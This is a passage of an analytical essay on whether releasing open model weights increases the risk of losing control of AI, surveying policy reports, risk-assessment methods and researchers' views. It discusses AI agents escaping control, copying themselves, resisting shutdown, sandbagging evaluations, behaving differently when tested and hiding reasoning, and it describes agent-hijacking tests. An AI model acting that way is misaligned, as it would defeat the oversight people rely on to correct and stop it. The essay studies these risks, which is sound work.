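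Safeguards built into open weights are still worth having. A criminal will remove them, but a small-business owner who wants her agent to stop and ask when the bank rejects her login has no reason to. The developer could also supply a scaffold that limits spending and asks for approval before using a new account. These measures could prevent many accidents, even though they are removable. They would not help users who weaken them by accident or who deliberately remove every restriction to see what happens, and a model with millions of users will have some of both.

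Other organisations can limit the damage whatever is in the weights. Banks can cap payments, and companies that rent out servers can check who their customers are. These defences also work against closed models and human criminals, so they are worth paying for even if loss of control turns out not to be a real risk. But they work only while agents cannot get round them. Once a model is good enough at hacking to obtain permissions that nobody gave it, the danger depends less on the permissions it was given and more on its weights.

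Ng's preference for regulating applications therefore makes most sense for models that can do little beyond what their operators and other people's security allow. If a model can reliably defeat those limits, regulators also need to examine the weights before release and find out how the model behaves when something blocks it. If they can't find out, regulating applications would leave them relying on every operator to contain a model that might be able to escape the operator's controls.

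## Whether loss of control is a reason to keep weights closed

An AI system that can evade its operator's controls is dangerous wherever it runs, including inside the company that trained it. So even people who are convinced that humanity could lose control of AI disagree about whether publishing the weights makes this more likely.

### Many operators and no recall

Andrew Dickson's 2025 post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that open models add to the risk. Dickson writes that researchers who work on controlling AI usually assume an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions. He thinks this is a fair assumption about large laboratories, which have the money and the motive, but not about everyone who can download a model. He predicts that some people will run agents in financial markets or cyberattacks with no safeguards,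 and that a few will deliberately give up control of them. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage, but Dickson expects that somebody will eventually try every possible use of an agent, however destructive.

He also thinks that once AI can work alone for long periods and improve itself, a single loss of control anywhere could be a global catastrophe. With open weights, the developer could not recall the model or switch it off. The developer's safety tests might not help much either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that they cover only the version tested. Other people fine-tune that version, merge it with other models, build agents on it and upload the results, and nobody has to repeat the tests. Toh and Jain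 would keep the most capable systems off download sites. They would also move a less capable system towards that category if it could acquire resources or change how it is deployed.

### The arithmetic of many operators

Suppose that every operator of a powerful AI system has the same chance, *p*, of losing control of it, and that one operator's failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that all *N* operators keep control is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

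chance of at least one loss of control = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each operator independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 5% with five operators and about 99% with 500. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, this looks like a very strong reason to keep the number of operators small.

But many operators would be running the same model, so their failures would not be independent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on a few similar models will share weaknesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures of agents on the same base model close to one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw. If it has the flaw, each operator has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and if it doesn't, no operator loses control. Each operator's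 overall chance is still 1%. For five operators, the chance of at least one failure is 4.1%, not much lower than before. For 500, it is only 10%, because nine times in ten there is no flaw. But when there is one, about 50 operators lose control, compared with an average of five if failures were independent.

Closed models have the same problem, since thousands of businesses may run agents on one of them. But after the first failure, the provider of a closed model can correct it for everyone or switch it off, whereas a correction to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. The number of operators may therefore matter less than what anyone can do once one has failed. Even so, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the risks in their framework for open-weight models, because they found no "substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse.

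The formula also assumes that every operator's system is equally capable. Operators outside the leading laboratories usually have weaker models and much less hardware. If each of the 500 operators had a 0.01% chance of failure instead of 1%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5%, the same as for five laboratories at 1% each. A reader who replied to Dickson pointed out that open weights do not come with computing power. Lack of computing power would hardly hinder someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, but it could severely limit an escaped AI that needed to run thousands of copies of itself.

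On the other hand, a model can become more capable after its weights are released. Another reply to Dickson gave the example of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply fine-tune it on a thousand worked examples to reason at length before answering, which nobody could have done when it came out. The chance of losing control of a model could therefore rise long after its developer last tested it.

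Some failures would also be more serious than others. A system that escaped inside a laboratory might be able to use a huge number of chips and the company's unpublished research. One that escaped from a small firm would have only what it could steal or earn. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, treats rogue AI as a real concern but predicts that models spreading themselves across the internet "wouldn't gain much power". It gives more weight to the risk of AI taking power from within an influential institution that has deployed it. If that is right, AI run by five laboratories could be more dangerous than AI run by 500 amateurs.

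The calculation is still a useful warning against judging a release by its most careful users. But its 1% figure is only an illustration, and working out how much danger a release adds would require separate estimates for laboratories, businesses and hobbyists.

### Whether the laboratories would have trouble first

In August 2024 Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, and asked several AI control researchers whether open models worried them. Most saw loss of control as mainly a problem for the laboratories. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the laboratories' more capable models, which would give the world time to stop further open releases.

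Dickson doubted that anyone would use this time well. A laboratory might not report what it had found. He considered Anthropic's disclosure commitments probably the strongest, and even Anthropic promised only summaries for models it had already deployed. Experts might disagree about whether the behaviour was serious, as they had about experiments in which models schemed against their developers. Other companies might keep publishing weights, and one open model would give everyone access. Governments would then have to agree on restrictions and enforce them worldwide within months. He pointed out that the weights of an early Llama model had leaked within a week of Meta sharing them with selected researchers, and that decades of enforcement have not stopped film piracy. Effective restrictions might require more surveillance than he wanted to live under.

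His point that one open model is enough also weakens the case for restraint by any single company. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, withholding another hardly reduces the danger. Loss of control is therefore a better reason for governments or developers to act together than for one company to act alone. But developers could each make that excuse in turn as models improve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one.

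Scott Alexander was less worried about open models when he wrote about them on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He estimated that the best of them were about six months behind the best closed ones, and expected the gap to continue. He argued that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, so hobbyists using open models would not be undoing safety that the laboratories had already achieved. If the laboratories did learn how to align it, their aligned models would have about six months to warn people and prepare defences before an open model became equally capable. The defenders would still have the better models after that.

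Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also fears loss of control and thinks that open models will matter little. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025), Dickson complained that the scenario left out open models. He asked how an escaped AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning a year later, when anyone might be able to run one just as capable. Kokotajlo answered that by then "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. He thought these systems would probably find and stop terrorists who used an older open model to build a biological weapon, but he was not confident about this.

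The same reasoning would apply to an escaped open model, because its danger depends partly on what the defenders have. But the defenders' own AI would have to be under control, and somebody would have to let it watch many people. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), Dickson objected that Kokotajlo was in effect relying on worldwide surveillance, which countries were unlikely to agree on in time. He also noted that AI was already starting to help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences did not exist.

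If safety depends on open models lagging behind closed ones, there is a case for ensuring that they do. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* describes a lag of one or two years as ideal. If open models seemed about to catch up, the thread would favour a compulsory waiting period of fixed length before a developer could publish a new model's weights. Defenders could use the model during that time. The rule would give people time to prepare, but companies in countries without it could ignore it.

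### Why Alexander does not want a ban now

Alexander considers misuse by criminals and terrorists a more troubling consequence of open weights than an AI takeover. He expects this misuse but does not want to spend political effort on preventing it in advance, because he thinks a small disaster would come in time to serve as a warning. Hackers would do billions of dollars' worth of damage, and governments would then panic and ban open weights. He thinks people do have to prepare beforehand for a takeover, because a superintelligent AI planning one would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

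He thinks bioterrorism would probably give some warning too. AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and an attack that killed two people would be enough to make governments act. But he acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack before a huge one. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point about freedom, because people who own their AI do not need a company's permission to use it.

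Alexander is therefore neutral. He says most AI safety organisations are too, and he knows of none that makes opposing open weights central to its work. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight models, but they present this as an unfortunate side effect.

He was once among several people who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because they assumed that advanced AI would be an algorithm anyone could copy and develop further. Once he understood how much computing power AI needs, he concluded that most people who download a model can use it but cannot improve it. The cheap upgrade to Llama 3 suggests that this is only partly true. He still fears superintelligence, but his belief about computing power changed his mind about openness.

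### Fear of takeover as a reason to publish

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, but in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025) he argued that publishing weights probably reduces this danger, at least up to a certain level of capability. Researchers outside AI companies can fine-tune an open model as they like, study a version that does not refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. Open models also show the public what AI can do.

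He applied this argument even to models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. He called the estimate very uncertain. But he thought the reduction in larger risks, above all loss of control, probably outweighed these deaths.

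Greenblatt's expected death toll from AI takeover and other causes is perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would save 100,000 lives if they reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. Someone whose expected toll was 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, would need a reduction of one part in 80 to save as many. So if open weights help at all, the people most afraid of AI have the most reason to accept the other harm open weights do. Greenblatt wrote that accepting that harm probably wouldn't make sense if he expected people to handle future risks reasonably well.

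The benefit of open weights is much less certain than the arithmetic. Open weights might also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thought was probably bad on balance. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large published models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the large ones closed without losing much safety research. Greenblatt expected researchers to use bigger models as their tools improved, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He also accepted that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

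He did not campaign for release because he thought it would cause deaths for an uncertain gain. He also expected open weights to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Developers would need good tests to tell when a model had reached either point. Another reader worried that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, so that the developer would think it harmless and release it, and the model would then copy itself across the internet.

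### How much evidence a restriction needs

Other supporters of openness do not claim that it makes AI easier to control. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025), who used to run public policy at the AI company Stability AI, argues that the dangers are too speculative to justify restrictions. He points out that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and treats this as a reason to allow powerful open models by default. He thinks governments should restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable, the evidence is reasonably strong and no cheaper remedy would work.

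Brooks worries about "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent AI from a few companies. In 2025 he saw American developers settling into a pattern of publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI had approved its open-weight release partly because the model was behind its closed ones. Brooks objects to open models permanently lagging behind closed ones, a prospect Alexander finds reassuring.

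Brooks is right that uncertainty alone can't justify every restriction, since anyone can imagine a disaster. But his standard has the same weakness as the industry letter's demand for demonstrated harms: proof of loss of control may come too late. Waiting also keeps both options open, because released weights can't be recalled. Brooks could answer that waiting has lasting effects too, if businesses and public agencies come to depend on a few suppliers in the meantime.

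His proposals allow for a compromise. If necessary, he would let governments require outside evaluations before release and a written decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. He compares powerful AI to fire, which people shared widely while they wrote fire codes and built fire engines. The comparison assumes that harm from AI would stay small enough to contain, which the two sides dispute.

### Four combinations of belief

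People disagree about whether loss of control is a real prospect and, separately, about whether open release would add to the risk. Those who doubt that it is a real prospect can still answer the second question by supposing that it is.

| | Open release would add to it | Open release would add little or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is a real prospect | Dickson, who does not support regulating open models today | Alexander, who is neutral on release |
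| Loss of control is doubtful or unreal | Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open release | LeCun, who favours open release |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open release could be disastrous if they are wrong about AI, while LeCun expects widely available good AI to defeat the bad kind. Greenblatt, whose position is close to Alexander's, fears a takeover but thinks that open weights probably make one less likely for now.

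None of the people in the table is asking for a ban. Dickson calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, and wrote his post partly hoping someone would find an alternative to regulation. Others who share both of his beliefs are less sympathetic to open release. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, says that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian MPs that publishing ever more powerful models could create an unstable world "that we won't be able to control", though his example was a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon.

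People can oppose releasing weights without believing in loss of control. As Bourgon's example shows, a person could dismiss the idea of a rogue AI and still want to keep weights away from terrorists. An official who dismissed it could also support a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which Zvi reports the White House considered in July 2026 because it saw them as a threat to national security. The administration objected to Chinese models, not to openness, since the commerce secretary was also meeting laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up.

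Believing that AI could escape human control is neither necessary nor sufficient for opposing the release of model weights. It is a reason to keep weights closed only if one also believes three other things: that an open model could escape before anyone had adequate defences, that withholding it would work even if competitors published theirs, and that the loss of safety research would not do more harm than release. Two people who both think an AI takeover is 30% likely could still disagree about any of these.

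Amodei would settle the question with mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he also mentioned research on new training methods that might make open-weight models safer. His approach would let developers publish the weights of some models and not others, if the tests can detect a model that is both able and inclined to escape human control.

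## How risk assessments of open-weight models treat autonomous AI

Amodei's proposal depends partly on tests for loss of control, but most published assessments of open-weight models instead estimate how much a model would help hackers or people who want to make a biological weapon. Many compare that help with what such people could already do.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a method. They had noticed that researchers were talking past one another. One group would show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information was on the internet. Both could be right. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the addition from open models, and defined it in terms of intentional misuse.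 An assessor takes six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

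One example is the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically. Attackers, who might be lone hackers, small groups or governments, already have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Both sides already use tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders also protect important systems with several layers of security and pay outsiders to report flaws.

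In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Closed models would not necessarily have stopped them, because a provider cannot easily tell whether a request to check a program for flaws comes from an attacker or the program's owner. Defenders could use language models too, for example to make a fuzzer cover more of a program's code. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to good tools and use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

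The last assumption now looks doubtful. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and that scientists expect open models to gain similar abilities. An assessor who repeated the six steps today might well reach a different answer, which is a strength of the method. Even in 2024, the method did not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims.

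### Applying the method to loss of control

Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. They also acknowledged that their method does not cover unforeseen dangers or weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. But an assessor could still try applying the six steps to loss of control. Suppose the accounting agent has moved to a rented server and made more copies of itself, and nobody can shut it down.

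The first difficulty is that there is no attacker to name, since the owner only wanted her accounts reconciled. An assessor could instead describe the failure as a combination of a small firm, a scaffold with internet access, a company card and a model that works around obstacles, but there are countless such combinations. When the threat is a criminal, the assessor can ask what he wants and look for the easiest way to get it, but an accident has no goal to suggest which combination to examine first.

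Assessors also lack a good baseline for the risk from autonomous AI. For misuse, they can start from crime figures and from what a search engine already offers, but neither covers an AI that copies itself to a rented server. The closest older technology is probably the computer worm. In 1988 a student released one that spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended. But a worm can only do what its programmer wrote, whereas a capable agent might find another way into a system when someone blocks the first.

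That leaves the risk from closed models as the baseline, and people disagree widely about it. At the end of the forecasting project described earlier, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If both groups agreed that releasing a certain model would increase the existing risk by one-hundredth, that would add 0.0012 percentage points to the sceptics' estimate and 0.2 points to the concerned group's, more than 160 times as much. So even when open models are compared with closed ones, the estimated added risk still depends on how dangerous people think AI is.

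Some existing defences, such as payment limits and checks on people who rent servers, would still work against an autonomous AI. The defenders' advantage is less certain than it is against hackers, because a company that guards its network with the same open model may be relying on a system with the same harmful tendencies.

Evidence of marginal risk is the hardest part of a loss-of-control assessment to provide, because there is no past case of full loss of control to study. Researchers can test for some of the capabilities and behaviors involved, such as whether a model can copy itself or resists shutdown, but they have to guess how these would combine outside the laboratory. The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Such an assessment would consist mostly of assumptions, which might take up only a paragraph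 in an assessment of phishing.

The comparison is still worth attempting because it clarifies what Dickson and Alexander would each need to show, though it cannot settle their disagreement over how much open models add to the danger from the laboratories' own systems.

### NTIA's footnote

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined a class of powerful "dual-use foundation models" by the serious risks they might pose. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The order also called for a report on models of this class whose weights were widely available. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely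 Available Model Weights*.

NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter examined weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA discussed the risk of AI evading human control mainly in a footnote to its *Glossary*, where it called the risk "as-yet speculative". It thought serious harm would probably require systems with more capabilities and broader permissions than those of the time. Because agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves, NTIA decided that a deeper discussion would not be useful.

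In the same footnote, NTIA observed that people can strip superficial safeguards from an open model, experiment with it, give it more permissions than its developer intended and use it in unexpected settings. Those are good reasons to think that open weights might make loss of control more likely, but NTIA did not pursue them. It returned to human control in the safety chapter, in a passage about how open models help alignment research. There it warned that malicious actors could make highly capable systems harder to control, which again treats the problem as misuse.

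NTIA's version of the marginal-risk test had three conditions. A risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and added by future releases to the risk from models people could already download. Loss of control meets the second condition more easily than biological weapons do, since people can learn from a library how a pathogen spreads, but a library cannot act by itself. NTIA did not examine whether loss of control meets the first condition, which is the disputed one.

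NTIA concluded in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence, agree on warning signs and thresholds, and measure the lag between closed and open models. It also rejected the idea that releasing an unsafe model is wise if equally unsafe ones are already available.

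Officials could have added loss of control to such a monitoring programme as agents improved. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order, including its definition that listed evasion of human control among the risks.

### Meta's thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set out scenarios in which a model might help cause a catastrophe. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that would give someone significant help with one of these scenarios, and would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. The word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the threshold for stopping development, because a model does not uniquely enable something that people can already do without it.

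The scenarios did not include loss of control, although Zuckerberg had listed it as a possible harm of AI seven months earlier. Meta added it in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026 and accompanied the launch of Muse Spark. Muse Spark was then a closed model, so Meta began formally assessing loss of control while it was withholding its best weights. The framework will be harder to apply as Meta resumes open releases, because an assessment that relies on Meta's own monitoring would not apply to a downloaded copy.

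### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, developers of open models had commonly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are useful for judging the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated such an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

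The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused, without losing its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system or solves a puzzle to find a hidden piece of text.

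The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. But it beat o3, an older closed model from OpenAI, on only one of four internal tests, and by one point. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

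The cybersecurity training achieved little. No model could complete the simulated break-ins to whole networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest capture-the-flag challenges to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

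The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because of problems specific to hacking. An AI trying to stay out of human control would also need to manage its time, use tools well and persist. Although the study was not designed to test for loss of control, it therefore offers some indirect reassurance about gpt-oss.

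OpenAI also tracked a third danger, AI self-improvement, which is closer to loss of control. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for it because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change this. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did test the ordinary version on fixing real software faults, reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff, and replicating published AI research. The gpt-oss models did no better than OpenAI's existing closed models, though on the staff's code changes they came within two percentage points of o4-mini.

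The decision not to fine-tune for self-improvement was reasonable for that model. But the tasks measure how well a model can do AI research, which does not determine whether it would accept shutdown. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, set thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not for autonomous replication or the undermining of safeguards, which it listed as "research categories". The testing organisation METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang sent OpenAI 22 recommendations about the fine-tuning study. Those OpenAI described all concern the tests for biological and cyber misuse.

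OpenAI did take misalignment into account in another way, by putting no direct training pressure on the written reasoning of the gpt-oss models so that users could monitor it. It had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Being able to monitor the reasoning might help the owner of the small firm, who would want to know that her agent was planning to break into a bank, but it would not help if an operator never read it.

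### A moving baseline

The gpt-oss study also showed that a model's marginal risk can fall because other companies release theirs first, even though the model itself is no less dangerous. This is a problem for assessing misuse as much as loss of control. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. During the study, two more Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI found them good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

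If every developer reasons like this, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a score of 80 on some test would be alarming, and the best open model scores 50. Ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully say it added little, yet the tenth model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

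The baseline could also mislead assessments of loss-of-control risk, because two models with equal scores on a hacking test may behave very differently. If the model already available stops and asks when a login fails, and the new one breaks in, the new one adds a risk that comparing their abilities would not show.

### Government and international assessments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's open-weight models in September 2025. It compared their abilities and costs with those of American models, and tested them for security weaknesses and political censorship. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions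 meant to divert them from the user's task.

That second test, of agent hijacking, comes closest to measuring loss of control, because a hijacked agent acts against its user's wishes. But the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, such as an email. CAISI did not report how often the agents departed from their tasks when nobody was trying to divert them, as happened in the accounting case.

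The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats loss of control more directly. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code have to assess the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as well as the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They have to consider the model's capabilities and propensities, how they plan to distribute it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards, so a plan to publish the weights has to be part of their assessment of loss of control. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

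The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence rather than testing particular models. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and discusses open weights separately as a risk-management problem. It found growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities needed to undermine human control, though not yet enough of them to cause loss of control. This finding covers both closed and open models, so it does not show how much open release adds to the risk.

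The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, separates open weights from loss of control more sharply in its summary for policymakers. Under open weights, it describes misuse as the shared international problem. Its priorities there include testing models that someone has deliberately retrained for harm, removing dangerous material from training data and tracing harmful models back to their origins. Loss of control appears under a different heading, with the oversight of automated AI development. The concern is that laboratories increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may not understand how the supervision works. The recommendations include checks on whether the supervising AI is trustworthy and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

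This division makes sense if many of the control researchers who spoke to Dickson are right that trouble is most likely to begin inside the leading laboratories. The main text of the Singapore Consensus follows it less strictly. It warns that people may deliberately release highly independent agents, and mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Some scientists fear that such systems could become like an invasive species on the internet. Such an agent would be harder to stop if it ran on downloaded weights.

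The same emphasis on misuse appears in research on safeguards. Casper and colleagues identified five groups of technical problems for open-weight models. Three concern harmful tampering, and the other two concern how developers release models and how to track them afterwards. One of the most promising safeguards is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this works better for whole fields of science than for simpler propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A developer can try to leave out virology, but it is much less clear what to leave out to stop a model from working around a bank's refusal.

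| Assessment | Main subject | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, February 2024 | Seven kinds of misuse | Set aside in a footnote |
| NTIA, July 2024 | Weapons and cyberattacks, along with social and economic effects | Postponed, mainly in a footnote |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Absent; added in the 2026 framework |
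| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Four severe risks | One of the four, for signatories that develop the most powerful models |
| Wallace and colleagues, August 2025 | Worst-case misuse in biology and cybersecurity | Not tested; OpenAI tested self-improvement without malicious fine-tuning |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security and censorship | Not tested, except for hijacking by attackers |
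| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Evidence on all major risks | Assessed as a malfunction, separately from open weights |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Research priorities | Mainly under automated AI development; open weights under misuse |

### When nobody measures a risk

There is a good case for measuring the risks for which evidence exists. Misuse has already harmed people, and testers have some idea how to test whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory. AI agents could do little on their own when NTIA wrote its report, so a long chapter on their escape would have been mostly guesswork. A bad test may also be worse than none, because a developer can cite a pass as evidence of safety. Some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a pass harder to trust.

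These omissions can mislead people who use the results. Wallace and colleagues measured two kinds of misuse and concluded that the marginal risk from releasing gpt-oss was small. They acknowledged that they might have left some areas unmeasured, but anyone who reads only the conclusion could easily think it covers every serious danger. An official who hears that NTIA advised against restrictions may not know that it had postponed assessing one of the three dangers in the definition it was using. Tse and colleagues at least stated openly that they had left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models, and explained why.

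Suppose an assessor estimates that releasing a model would cause 100 deaths a year through misuse. She has no good estimate for loss of control, but thinks the release might add between zero and one in a million to the yearly chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that means between zero and 8,000 expected deaths a year. If she leaves loss of control out and reports a total of 100, she is in effect counting it as zero. But if she uses the highest figure she can imagine, a guess will outweigh everything she has measured, and she could justify banning almost anything. It would be more honest to report the 100 and state that it excludes loss of control.

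When a danger hasn't been measured, the decision to release a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, with each model's tier depending on demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, so an unmeasured danger is a reason to delay release. The same danger would not prevent release under the industry letter's preference for restrictions tied to demonstrated harms. Someone who fears loss of control will naturally prefer the first rule, even if they agree about every test result with a skeptic who prefers the second.

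The gaps in these assessments do not show that all assessors hold the tool view. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. But OpenAI tracked self-improvement and later endorsed the call for ways to pace AI development, and Zuckerberg had publicly named loss of control before Meta's framework omitted it. A method built around attackers has no obvious place for a danger that involves no attacker, whatever its users believe. This may be partly why discussions of open weights keep returning to hackers and viruses.

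The method in OpenAI's worst-case study could be adapted to autonomous AI. Since some people will deliberately set agents loose, a developer could train a copy of its model to evade shutdown, give it the best available scaffold and test how far it gets in a sealed simulation of the internet. The developer would not have to guess how often the model would try to escape, because it would have trained the copy to try. If even that copy failed early, this would be good evidence that releasing the weights would add little risk for now, though the developer would need a wide margin because people can improve a model after release. If the copy succeeded, safety would depend on how the ordinary model tends to behave and on other people's defences, and the developer would know this while it could still withhold the weights.

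## How capable open-weight agents became between 2024 and 2026

In July 2024, NTIA did not examine loss of control at length because AI agents could not yet carry out complex tasks by themselves. For those who held the tool view, it was natural to expect open models to remain assistants that answer a question and then wait for the next one. Andreessen had described AI as something that responds to prompts, and LeCun's comparison with printing suggests something just as passive. Those who held the agent view expected models to carry out longer and longer tasks alone, and Dickson thought that anyone would be able to download them.

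Neither expectation strictly follows from the view behind it. An autopilot flies for hours without having aims, and an AI with aims might be too incompetent to pursue them for long. But people can measure how long a task a model can complete, and the measurements since 2024 clearly favour the second expectation.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, then train it on examples of good answers. Neither stage gives it much practice at working through a long problem, noticing a mistake and trying another approach.

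Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that has to pass some tests. The model makes several attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a correct solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

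advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the words in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

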